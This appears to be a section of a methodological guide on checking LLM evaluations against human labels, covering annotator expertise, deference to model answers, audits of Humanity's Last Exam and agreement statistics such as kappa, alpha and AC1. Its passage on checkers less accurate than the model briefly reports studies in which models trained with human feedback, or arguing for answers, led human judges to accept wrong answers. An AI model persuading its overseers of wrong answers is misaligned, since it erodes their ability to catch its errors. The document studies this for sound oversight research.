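The models' criteria mostly restated the request and sometimes contradicted the specialists. One model's criterion called for an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term "glycemic index" left out. Teachers wanted a hint to stop after one step, but a model's criterion called for the next steps in full.

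Newer AI systems don't seem to have closed this gap without expert guidance. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares how an AI judge guided by experts and two AI agents that wrote their own scoring rules from a minimal task description rated the sources behind model answers. It reports that the guided judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79 on spotting bad sources, while the unguided agents reached 0.30 (Codex) and 0.03 (Claude), the latter about chance level. The comparison was preliminary, and fuller instructions might have helped the agents.

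In Szymanski and colleagues' study, the three groups' criteria also became more alike after people read the answers, because everyone began to write about features the answers happened to have. Dietitians who had written nothing about layout now wanted bulleted lists. Reading the answers also helped specialists notice problems. One dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them. Both effects are a reason to write the codebook before looking at any outputs and to add to it afterwards.

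### Letting annotators skip

The student could also leave blank the notes that seem too hard. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) allowed this in *xVerify*, where eight people judged whether models' answers to exam-style questions matched the reference answers. Six people with bachelor's degrees did most of the labelling, and two with master's degrees handled difficult cases. The guidelines let annotators skip an answer if they couldn't judge it because the subject was unfamiliar, and better-qualified annotators would label it later. The guidelines give no count of the skipped items.

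Suppose the model is right on 141 of the 150 notes that need no pharmacology and on 25 of the 50 that do. Its true accuracy on the student's 200 notes is then 166 out of 200, or 83%. The student recognises that 40 of the 50 pharmacology notes are too hard and skips them, and the model is right on half of those. The other 10 look easy, like the one about the fall.

| Rule | Notes judged | Model's true accuracy on those notes | Wrong answers that get accepted |
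|---|---|---|---|
| No skipping | 200 | 83% | 16 of 34 |
| Skip, then drop the note | 160 | 91% | 5 of 14 |
| Skip, then send the note to a pharmacist | 200 | 83% | 5 of 34 |

The last column assumes that the student lets through 1 of the 9 wrong answers on easy notes, 15 of the 25 on hard notes when skipping isn't allowed, and 4 of the 5 on hard notes that look easy. It also assumes that the pharmacist makes no mistakes.

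Skipping removes most of the student's false acceptances. Four of the five that remain come from notes the student thought were easy and so didn't skip. Skipping also changes the sample. The 160 notes left are easier for the model too, so even a perfect annotator would now report 91% accuracy. If the paper discloses the 40 skips, readers can at least work out that the model's accuracy on all 200 notes is between 73% (wrong on every skipped note) and 93% (right on every one), assuming the labels on the rest are correct.

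Annotators can also sort items by expertise before judging them. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked annotators with computer science backgrounds to mark research questions as within, near or outside their expertise, and discarded the questions outside it. Each person then judged five sets of model-written reports. This makes the judgements better informed, but they cover only questions that an annotator felt able to judge.

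An annotator who knows only part of a field may still be able to rule out wrong answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses this for questions that span so many specialties that no one expert can confirm the answer. For example, if a patient with liver damage takes five drugs, a cardiologist may be able to say only that the heart drug is not to blame. If the excluded drug is equally likely to be any of the four innocent ones, a model that answers wrongly will name it a quarter of the time. So if the model names the excluded drug in 6% of cases, it is wrong in about 24%. The assumption of equal likelihood is weak, because people tend to exclude options that are obviously wrong. A decent model rarely picks those, so the estimate understates its error rate.

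### The answer on the screen

Partial knowledge does more damage when the annotator sees the model's answer before labeling. Suppose 20 notes are too hard for the student and the model is wrong on 10 of them. If the student guesses without seeing the model's answers, about 5 of the wrong answers will show up as disagreements, along with about 5 of the right ones. This is a poor check, but it gives the researchers specific notes to review. If the student sees the model's answers first and knows no reason to reject them, the easiest thing is to accept them. The spreadsheet could then show 20 agreements, including all 10 wrong answers.

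Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, in which online workers tagged quotations with themes, shows how strong this pull can be. Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's tags by 40%. When the workers saw the tags, the overlap was 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Disclosing that the tags came from an AI did not prevent this. When the suggested tags were already highlighted, the overlap between GPT-4's tags and those chosen by all five workers rose from 8% to 38%. Among workers who saw the tags as text, the number of quotations tagged with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

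The workers also kept paying attention when they had suggestions, failing the built-in comprehension questions about as often as they did without them. They reported more confidence in their answers with suggestions, so asking the student how sure they feel would not reveal the problem.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how much seeing suggestions changed workers' answers, but it does show what makes people more or less likely to accept an error. Workers who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. A spreadsheet that asks the student to justify each cross but not each tick would also discourage rejections, so it should ask for both. Workers with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor opening the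 session with three wrong figures in a row made a clear difference, though the wrong figures might have been expected to make people more careful.

Specialists may be less easily swayed by a model's answers, but researchers often don't check. For *ROBoto2* (2025), a dataset on the risk of bias in clinical trials, expert annotators could see and edit everything the model produced. The team could count the edits, but acknowledges that it can't rule out that the model influenced the answers the experts didn't change. It left measuring that influence to later work.

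Permanently hiding the model's answers also has a drawback, since models notice things that people overlook. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which has people and models label what a text reveals about its speaker, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own first judgement. The model's labels then revealed cases the annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker who is probably vegetarian because they remark that a dish doesn't look vegetarian. For the discharge notes, the student could label blind, lock the labels, and only then open the model's answers, recording any changes in a separate column.

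### When the checker is right less often than the model

This gets harder as models improve, because a non-specialist may be checking a model that is right more often than they are. An early sign was the training study from the last section, in which evaluators misjudged more answers after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another was a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which a language model argued for an answer that was right only half the time. As the model got stronger, judges agreed with it more often and became less accurate.

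Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a setting closer to ordinary validation. They gave 192 people two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answers were right on three of each person's four questions. On their own, the participants were right 55% of the time. After questioning the model at length, they reached 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its initial answers.

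A rough estimate from the counts is that participants ended up siding with the model on about 82% of the questions where its initial answer was right and about 62% of those where it was wrong. A student with these rates would measure an accuracy of 81% for a model that is right 95% of the time and 73% for one that is right 55% of the time, and so would have trouble telling an excellent model from a bad one.

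Deferring to the model every time would have raised the participants' scores but hidden all of the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues also found signs of deference in data from an earlier experiment, which had reported that people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone. They concluded that some of the gain on factual questions may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring when they didn't. That strategy works only as long as people know things that the model gets wrong.

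Some participants caught errors without specialist knowledge. They reached the right answer in 72 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. Showing people the model's arguments for both options also improved their accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, though not their accuracy overall. In a second study, however, participants who researched GPT-4's answers online grew more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

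The annotators in Hwang and colleagues' study had much more relevant training but still showed a milder form of the effect. Four of them judged reports on questions they had picked near or within their expertise, and all five judged reports on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. Their overall agreement with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 66.7% on the picked questions and 58.7% on the written ones. When the researchers reviewed disagreements about whether a paragraph was relevant, annotators kept their own answer 15–17% of the time in both settings. Otherwise, they tended to switch to the judge's answer on the questions they knew less well and to call the difference a matter of opinion on the ones they knew best.

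Expertise may not fully explain the difference, because each setting had few questions (20 in one and 25 in the other) and the questions were not the same. On relevance alone, annotators agreed with the judge more on the topics they knew best. But the overall figures show that an LLM judge can agree more closely with people who know less, so a study that validates the judge with near-experts may find it more accurate than one that uses people who know the topic well.

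## Do results change when specialists do the labelling?

A study's conclusion can hold even if the annotator makes many mistakes. For example, the better of two models may still score higher. To find out whether the mistakes matter, researchers can have people with more and less training judge the same items, or rescore existing judgements against new labels from specialists. These checks change some conclusions but not others.

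### Translations

Machine translation is the best-known case. In 2018, Microsoft researchers used ratings by bilingual crowd workers to report that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Toral and colleagues reassessed the claim that year by having professional translators and non-experts compare the same translations. The professionals agreed with one another more often and were better at telling human translations from machine ones. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk found that professional translators preferred human translations more strongly when they read whole documents instead of single sentences.

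In 2021, Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark the errors in translations by the top systems from a 2020 competition. Their ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' ratings, and it placed human translations clearly above the machine ones. But the professionals also saw the full documents and followed a more detailed procedure, so their training may explain only part of the difference.

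Newer work raises doubts about the human labels. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that for some languages and subjects, models agreed with human annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. The researchers warn against concluding that models can replace people, because agreement among the annotators was weak. The annotators had particular trouble sorting errors into fine categories.

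*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared professional translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with translations by a language model. The model scored higher on automatic metrics, but readers preferred the human translations. However, readers often chose whichever version they believed a person had written, and their preferences varied mostly from book to book. A single reader judging one book could easily have preferred the model's translation.

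### The same X-rays with two sets of labels

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same annotators' answers against different reference labels. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this twice, four weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI system that showed its answer after the student's first attempt. The researchers chose the images so that the AI would be wrong on 15 of the 50.

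The X-rays already had labels from a public research collection. The students matched those labels 60.4% of the time alone and 65.3% with the AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A radiologist and two radiologists in training then graded the images on the standard five-point scale, without seeing the existing labels. After discussing their disagreements, they gave 23 images grade 1, which means it is unclear whether the patient has the disease. The students' accuracy on the other 27 was 78.4% alone and 80.8% with the AI.

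The table shows how much the AI's benefit depended on the labels and the images. An odds ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a higher number means it raised the odds of a correct answer.

| Reference labels | Images | Odds ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research collection | All 50 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Research collection | The 23 unclear ones | 1.37 | Yes |
| Research collection | The 27 clear ones | 1.14 | No |
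| Panel | The 27 clear ones | 1.16 | No |
| Panel, unclear images counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | No |
| Panel, unclear images counted as arthritic | All 50 | 1.11 | No |

On the clear images, the two sets of labels gave almost the same result, so the conclusion depended on how the researchers handled the unclear ones. The AI was trained on other images from the same collection, using the collection's labels. Where radiologists could not settle on an answer, it steered students towards the collection's answer, which counted as an improvement when students were graded against those labels. The AI may still have helped a little on the clear images, since a second statistical test found a small effect there.

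The students also look much better against the panel's labels, but 21 of the 27 clear images showed arthritis, so a student who always answered yes would have scored 78% too. More extraverted students were less accurate against the collection's labels, but this association disappeared against the panel's labels.

The panel's labels aren't necessarily better. Before discussion, the three readers had a kappa of only 0.18 on the exact grade, although they were within one grade of each other 84% of the time. Their grades were also more severe than the collection's. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude that their results were unstable across two sets of expert labels, but don't claim that either set is correct.

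### Checking the crowd workers

Poor reference labels can also make a model's correct answers look wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had language models and crowd workers who had passed a qualification test check short computer-written texts, such as weather forecasts and football reports, for errors against the underlying data. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the models' annotations, the ones they judged correct overlapped with the workers' annotations by only 24%, or 51% if the type of error didn't have to match.

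The researchers then checked 108 of the workers' annotations and found 49 of them correct, or about 45%. Another 4 were partly correct, 17 had the wrong type of error, 31 were simply wrong, and the researchers couldn't decide on the remaining 7. The models did about as well, with 49.5% of their annotations correct across this task and a harder one on propaganda.

Many of the workers' mistakes were in the type of error they chose. If the 17 annotations with the wrong type still marked real problems, about 65% of the workers' annotations did. These workers could therefore be much more useful to a study that only needs to know whether a text contains an error than to one that needs to know which error it is.

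The re-check has the same weakness as the student's spreadsheet, though, because each verdict behind the 45% is mainly one person's. Seven researchers divided up the work and discussed unclear cases, but they didn't have time to judge any annotation twice. They do know the task much better than the workers do.

### An exam with disputed answers

Specialists also overturn labels that other specialists have approved. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of very hard questions for testing language models, written and reviewed by specialists. The same year, the research company FutureHouse audited its 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using independent specialists and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and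 supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, which would limit how much their specialist training could help.

Ríos blames the way the exam's creators selected questions. They chose questions that the leading models got wrong, which also favours questions with a wrong official answer. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. The creators keep the 190 sound questions that the models failed. They also keep nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly appears to fail it. Faulty questions therefore rise from 5% of the submissions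 to about 21% of the exam.

Phan and colleagues added their own checks in a revision of their paper. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, a lower figure than the audit's. The figure rises to 25%, closer to the audit's result, if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between the two estimates may therefore come from how many specialists have to object before a question counts as faulty.

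Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in the exam. Outside specialists reviewed each question, several models tried to answer it, and an internal team of experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions without changes and revised 1,143, fixing wrong answers, ambiguous wording and missing information. They left 689 undecided, some because the experts disagreed and others because nobody on the team had the right knowledge.

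Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. Some of this increase may be an artefact, because the reviewers found suspicious questions by looking for disagreement between the models and the official answers. That method catches questions where the models were right and the official answer was wrong, but it is less likely to catch those where the models gave the same wrong answer as the official one.

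### Political texts

Results can also be similar when non-specialists do the labelling. In the political science study by Nakamura and colleagues, the three doctoral students were not experts on most of the 14 projects' topics. For three of the projects, the researchers could compare the students' labels with those of the original annotators. The students disagreed with the original annotators no more than with one another.

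For two other projects, the researchers recruited five political scientists with doctorates who worked on the relevant topic. One project concerned United Nations speeches that present climate change as a security threat, and the other World Bank loan conditions about government budgets. The specialists labelled 20 texts per project. Thirteen language models had mostly given the same label to each text in one half of this set, and had split over the texts in the other half. The table shows how often two people gave a text the same label.

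| Pair of annotators | Texts the models agreed on | Texts that divided the models |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Two students | 93% | 60% |
| A student and a specialist | 90% | 56% |
| A crowd worker and a specialist | 68% | 66% |
| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

On this evidence, specialists and students are almost interchangeable. Replacing a student with a specialist wouldn't have settled the difficult texts, because specialists agreed with one another on only 60% of them, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. There were only 20 texts of each kind, so small differences in the table mean little, including the crowd workers' slight lead on the difficult ones.

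The students, however, had training in political science and lacked only knowledge of the particular topic. The crowd workers are a better test of labelling without specialist training, and they did much worse on the easy texts. Across all 14 projects, their average agreement with the students was 0.20 on the chance-corrected alpha scale, compared with 0.33 for the language models. Both scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately included many difficult texts.

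Lack of knowledge may not be the main reason the workers' labels differed from the students'. Two workers agreed on only 60% of the easy texts. A shared misunderstanding of the topic would have made them agree more often, so carelessness or confusion about the instructions seems more likely. Workers who knew more about politics or had more education weren't reliably closer to the students once the researchers accounted for which project the workers had worked on, though with 165 workers the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

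### When the specialists disagree

A study with specialist raters can still fail to reach a conclusion. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems plan better medical research when they can use a package of written procedures and analysis tools. Six models had to work out how to use gene activity to predict which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy, a treatment that helps the immune system attack tumours. Two experts rated all 21 results from 1 to 7 without knowing which came from systems with the package.

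The average rating was 5.50 with the package and 5.11 without it, a difference of 0.39 points. The two experts' ratings of the same result differed by more than that, 0.67 points on average. A real effect could still be detectable, because averaging partly cancels out disagreements about individual results. But with only 21 results, too much noise remained, and the plausible range for the difference between the two averages was −0.04 to 0.90. The experts also didn't agree on which results were better. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters give identical scores and around 0 when their scores are unrelated, was −0.15.

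Four reviewers with a general biomedical background rated the same results, with two reviewers per result. They also gave the package a small advantage of 0.26 points, again within the noise. But their ratings of individual models differed from the experts'. The reviewers found that the package improved Kimi K2.6's results by 1.68 points, while the experts saw no improvement. For GPT-5.4, the experts saw a gain of 1.25 points and the reviewers only 0.23.

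Yao and colleagues suggest that the package may have made Kimi's work better organised without fixing the problems that experts noticed. That would fit the dietary study, where lay users asked for a clear layout and didn't mention safety. But each of these comparisons is based on three or four results, and the researchers work for the company whose package they tested.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, show in more detail how specialists disagree. Three experts rated 200 written conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support, using a total of 21 questions from four existing or new rating schemes. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement.

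The median kappa between experts was 0.58, but agreement depended heavily on the question. The experts agreed well on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's feelings (median 0.76), because they could look for questions in the text. They agreed much less on whether the reply communicated an understanding of those feelings (median 0.29).

The crowd workers' median agreement with the experts was only 0.33, and the workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. For example, the experts considered one supporter's reply, "Yea, we all wish things were different", dismissive. Of the crowd workers who rated it, one agreed, another thought that it validated the person's emotions, and two others saw it as encouraging or understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one worker saw validation or understanding. No two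 experts disagreed in that way. A company that relied on crowd workers to test its chatbot would probably overestimate how empathic the chatbot is by the experts' standards.

The people who had asked for support also rated how the replies made them feel. However, on six of nine questions the crowd workers came closer to those ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both groups were being polite. It is also possible that experts judge whether a reply follows good practice, while the person receiving it knows whether it helped. If researchers want to measure how supported people feel, the experts' labels may be less valid than the crowd workers'.

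### Can a codebook replace training?

Some results may have held while others changed because non-specialists do well only when the codebook contains the knowledge they need. Many of these cases fit that explanation. The doctoral students applied written definitions and matched the specialists. A reviewer of Humanity's Last Exam could not have learned from any codebook whether the official answer to an obscure chemistry question was right. The research assistants who sorted medication discrepancies, described earlier, matched a pharmacist well overall but failed on the category "Other", where a definition helps least.

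Nakamura and colleagues tested part of this explanation directly. In one of their projects, annotators decided whether advice to US presidents during Cold War crises concerned the adversary's domestic politics. The students' agreement was poor, with an alpha of about 0.27. The researchers then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance on mixed cases. When the students relabelled the same texts, alpha rose to 0.64.

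The students were also the researchers, so they already knew the texts and had helped write the rules. The crowd workers provide a fairer test, because the researchers randomly assigned each of them to the old or new version of the codebook. Agreement among the workers was close to chance with the old version, at 0.05, and 0.36 with the new one. Their agreement with the students rose only from 60% to 66% of labels. With 20 texts and about ten workers per version, that increase could be chance.

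The students' labels give slight evidence of the same pattern. With the old codebook, the students agreed with the project's original annotators more than with one another, but with the new one the two rates were about the same. Agreement among the students must therefore have risen by more than their agreement with the original annotators. So the clearer codebook made labels more reliable, but the evidence that it brought them closer to the specialists' labels is weak.

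Other results count against the explanation. The workers who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues missed most of the errors that required understanding the rules. They had the rules on their screens, but most couldn't apply them.

The study of empathy also suggests that clear questions are not enough. The workers who labelled one of its four sets of conversations had an hour of training. Even on the fairly simple question of whether a reply explored the other person's feelings, their agreement with the experts was 0.51, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between experts. Workers were also only slightly more likely to agree with the experts on questions where the experts agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.17 between the two kinds of agreement. Workers met the researchers' threshold for high agreement on only one question, whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, which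 people learn to recognise without professional training.

A long codebook doesn't guarantee accurate labels from non-specialists either. Nakamura and colleagues also had the students sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories, using other researchers' detailed instructions. The students' agreement with the published labels was 0.46, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.64 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.67 with the same instructions. The students may have known too little about Pakistan, or found 12 categories hard to keep in mind. The models may also have seen the published dataset during training.

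Some skills are hard to put into written instructions. The radiologists grading knees shared a standard scale and had years of practice, but they still rarely agreed on the exact grade. A student using the same scale is unlikely to do better.

A codebook therefore seems to work when it gives a rule that the annotator can apply directly to the text, and when the annotator takes care to apply it. A better test would have specialists and non-specialists label the same items with both a short and a detailed codebook, to see whether the detailed one narrows the gap between the two groups.

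One line each in the codebook would settle the penicillin and trimethoprim cases in the discharge notes. The codebook could also say that a high potassium level counts as a reaction if the doctors then stopped ramipril or spironolactone. But the student would need a similar rule for every other drug and abnormal result, so the codebook would have to cover much of pharmacology.

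## What can agreement statistics show?

Researchers usually test a codebook by having two or more people apply it separately to the same notes and measuring how often they agree. Raw percentage agreement can be misleading, because two people who label carelessly will still agree on many notes by chance. Several statistics correct for this, but they can give very different results for the same labels.

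Suppose two students label the same 100 discharge notes for drug reactions. Both write "absent" on 90 notes and "present" on 2. On the other 8, each student writes "present" on 4 notes that the other labels "absent". The students agree on 92% of all the notes, but on only 2 of the 10 that at least one of them labeled "present".

### Five measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. Here it was 92%. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, James (2026) calls percent agreement a useful baseline that can overstate reliability, especially when one label is much more common than the others.

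Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two annotators got beyond chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Each student labels 6% of the notes "present". By chance, they would both choose "present" on 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.4%, of the notes and "absent" on 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 88.7%, and kappa is 0.29.

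Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped items. It also works with rating scales, because researchers can count a large gap between ratings as a worse disagreement than a small one. If they square the gap, a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2.

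For the two students, alpha is also 0.29. James describes alpha and kappa as equivalent for two annotators with complete data, but they differ when the annotators use the labels at different rates. If the first student had written "present" on all 8 disputed notes, alpha would still be 0.29 but kappa would rise to 0.31, even though the students would disagree about how common reactions are. This is because kappa's chance agreement is based on each annotator's own mix of labels, while alpha's is based on everyone's labels pooled.

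Gwet's AC1, from the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance. It assumes that annotators guess on only some of the notes, and on fewer of them when nearly all the notes have the same label. For yes-or-no labels, the estimate is:

> chance agreement = 2 × share of "present" labels × share of "absent" labels

For the students that comes to 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 11.3%, and AC1 is 0.91.

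The intraclass correlation is used for numerical ratings, such as a doctor's score from 1 to 5 for the safety of a model's advice. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between the raters or random error. Researchers have to state which version they used, because the versions can give different values. If one doctor always gives exactly one point more than another, the consistency version is 1 and the absolute agreement version is lower.

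| Measure | Corrects for chance? | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No | Categories, as a figure to report beside the others |
| Cohen's kappa | Yes | Categories, exactly two annotators who labelled everything (a weighted version handles ordered ratings) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Yes | Categories or scales, two or more annotators, gaps allowed |
| Gwet's AC1 | Yes | Categories, two or more annotators, especially when one label dominates (a sister measure, AC2, handles ordered ratings) |
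| Intraclass correlation | Yes, by comparing variation between items with variation between raters | Numerical scores, two or more raters |

None of the five suits a task in which annotators mark passages in a text, because there is no fixed list of items to agree on. James notes that researchers then often treat one annotator's passages as the answer key and calculate the other's F1 against it.

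### Why the same labels give 0.29 and 0.91

Suppose the students label a different 100 notes, in which reactions are common. They agree on "present" for 46 and on "absent" for 46, and they disagree on 8, as before. Agreement is still 92%, but kappa is 0.84.

The difference comes from how much disagreement chance would produce. In the first set, students who assigned their labels at random would disagree on about 11 notes. The real students disagreed on 8, only 29% fewer. In the second set, random labelling would produce 50 disagreements, far more than the students' 8. AC1 is also 0.84 for the second set, because the two estimates of chance agreement are equal when the labels are evenly split.

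Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe a low kappa despite high agreement as a paradox and set out the advantages of AC1. The choice between the two statistics can substantially change the reliability a paper reports. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, four pairs of clinicians judged whether patients had schizoid personality disorder, and each pair agreed on at least 88% of cases. The lowest kappa was 0.57, and the same pair's AC1 was 0.76.

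AC1 has its own weakness, though. Suppose the second student writes "absent" on all 100 notes without reading them, while the first student still marks 6 as "present". They agree on 94% of the notes. Kappa falls to 0, since the second student's labels contain no information, but AC1 rises to 0.94. Kappa would be more useful in a study meant to find rare drug reactions, because its low value would alert researchers to the problem. AC1 is more informative if researchers only want to know how many of the labels a similar annotator would repeat.

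The simplest solution is to publish the four counts (90, 2, 4 and 4), so that readers can calculate any of these figures and see that the students agreed on just two reactions.

### Thresholds and margins of error

Most papers interpret kappa using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". These cut-offs are not based on evidence, and as *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out, Landis and Koch themselves called them arbitrary.

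*Evaluating inter-rater reliability* reports a stricter scale by McHugh, who objected to calling 0.61 "substantial" in settings like clinical laboratories. On McHugh's scale, 0.60 to 0.79 is "moderate". Social scientists who use alpha commonly want at least 0.80, accept values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions, and discard anything lower. So a value of 0.65 could count as substantial, moderate or unusable, depending on the scale.

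When yes-or-no labels are evenly split, two annotators with a kappa of 0.61 agree on about 80% of the notes. That kappa is therefore not the same as the 61% agreement rate that McHugh argued leaves an error rate of about 40%.

No fixed cut-off can work for every dataset, because kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of notes correctly, whether or not the note contains a reaction, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the notes contain a reaction but 0.25 if only 5% do, even though their accuracy is the same. The scales don't transfer between measures either. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1. The personality disorder study did this when it called its AC1 of 0.76 "substantial".

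Agreement statistics also need a margin of error, which can be very wide. Under a standard large-sample formula, the students' kappa of 0.29 has a range of about −0.07, which is worse than chance, to 0.65. The 0.84 from the evenly split notes has a range of about 0.73 to 0.95. The first range is so wide because that kappa depends heavily on a handful of notes. If the students had agreed on "present" for just two of the eight disputed notes, one from each student's four, kappa would have been 0.54.

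James prefers these ranges to p-values, which show only whether agreement is better than chance, a very low bar for a codebook. For small samples, it may be best not to calculate kappa. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan* (2026), which rated six provinces and territories on six criteria, concluded that a kappa from 36 ratings would be more likely to mislead than inform. Reporting the number of ratings on which people initially disagreed would avoid this problem and still be informative.

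### One annotator and a model

A study with a single annotator often reports a kappa too, but it measures agreement between the annotator and the model. In the earlier example, a student and a model each label 200 notes. Both mark 36 as yes, only the model marks 20, only the student marks 12, and neither marks the other 132. The student and the model agree on 84% of the notes, and kappa is 0.59.

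Inter-annotator agreement is evidence about the reference labels. When two trained people agree closely, they have shown that the codebook leads different readers to the same answer. The 0.59 doesn't show this, because one of the two annotators is the model being tested. The formula gives the same result if the student and the model swap places, so 0.59 scores the student as much as the model. Correcting for chance doesn't remove mistakes that the two share. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) make a related objection in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, that agreement measures describe how consistent a group is, whereas a study of a model needs to compare the model with the group.

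The only human reliability a lone annotator can measure is their own. The student can label some of the notes again after a few weeks, without looking at the first labels or the model's answers, and calculate kappa between the two rounds. Medical researchers do this routinely. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* compared three readers' first and second readings of scans of hip and knee replacements, and also compared the readers with one another.

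Relabelling can reveal carelessness. If 10% of the student's labels change, and the changes are random slips equally likely in both rounds, then roughly 5% of the labels in each round are slips. Low agreement between rounds is a problem for the study, because if the student can't reproduce their own labels, other annotators probably can't either.

A high score is much weaker evidence, because the student has the same gaps in knowledge in both rounds. It also doesn't show whether a colleague would apply the same standard. The Dutch physician and pharmacist described earlier agreed well with their own judgements a year later, but far less with those of a second pair.

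### Agreeing with each other and not with a specialist

Adding annotators doesn't guarantee valid labels, even if the annotators agree. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. Annotators can also misread good guidelines in the same way.

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like an example. In the study, 24 undergraduate linguistics students labelled sentences from 22 TED talks in eleven subject areas, with two students per talk. The students, who had trained in the underlying theory for a semester, first decided whether a sentence was evaluative, meaning that it expressed a feeling, a moral judgement or an opinion about the quality of something. A senior researcher with experience of the theory then labelled 440 of the sentences, 40 from each subject area.

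The students' agreement with each other on the entertainment talks was among the highest of any subject, with a kappa above 0.5. When the researchers added the senior researcher's labels, alpha for all three people on entertainment was among the lowest. Agreement on politics also fell, from high among the students to only fair among all three. Across all subjects, average alpha was 0.38 for the students and 0.30 with the senior researcher included.

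The drop is probably larger than the difference between those averages. The three-person figure includes the students' agreement with each other, so if the three pairs contribute about equally, the students' agreement with the senior researcher would be nearer 0.26. But the two figures come from different sets of sentences, and 40 sentences per subject is a small sample. Results can also be erratic. In the psychology talks, the students agreed poorly on which sentences expressed feelings, but alpha for the three people on the same question was at least 0.83.

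It's also not certain that the senior researcher was right, because this kind of labelling is subjective. Imamovic and colleagues discuss sentences that can be read in more than one way, such as a speaker's remark that "it's been a weird 100 years". One student labelled this as an opinion about a thing, and the other as a judgement of people, since "weird" often describes them. A second senior researcher might well have agreed with the students on some sentences. Still, the study shows that two people can agree well by the usual standards while applying a different rule from the specialist whose labels the study treats as correct. Without the specialist's labels for the entertainment talks, the students' kappa would have looked reassuring.

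### Averaging several raters

So far the question has been whether two people give the same answer. When several people score each item, researchers often average the scores, and the average is more reliable than any one person's score because individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement for *k* raters:

> reliability of the average = (k × reliability of one rater) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × reliability of one rater)

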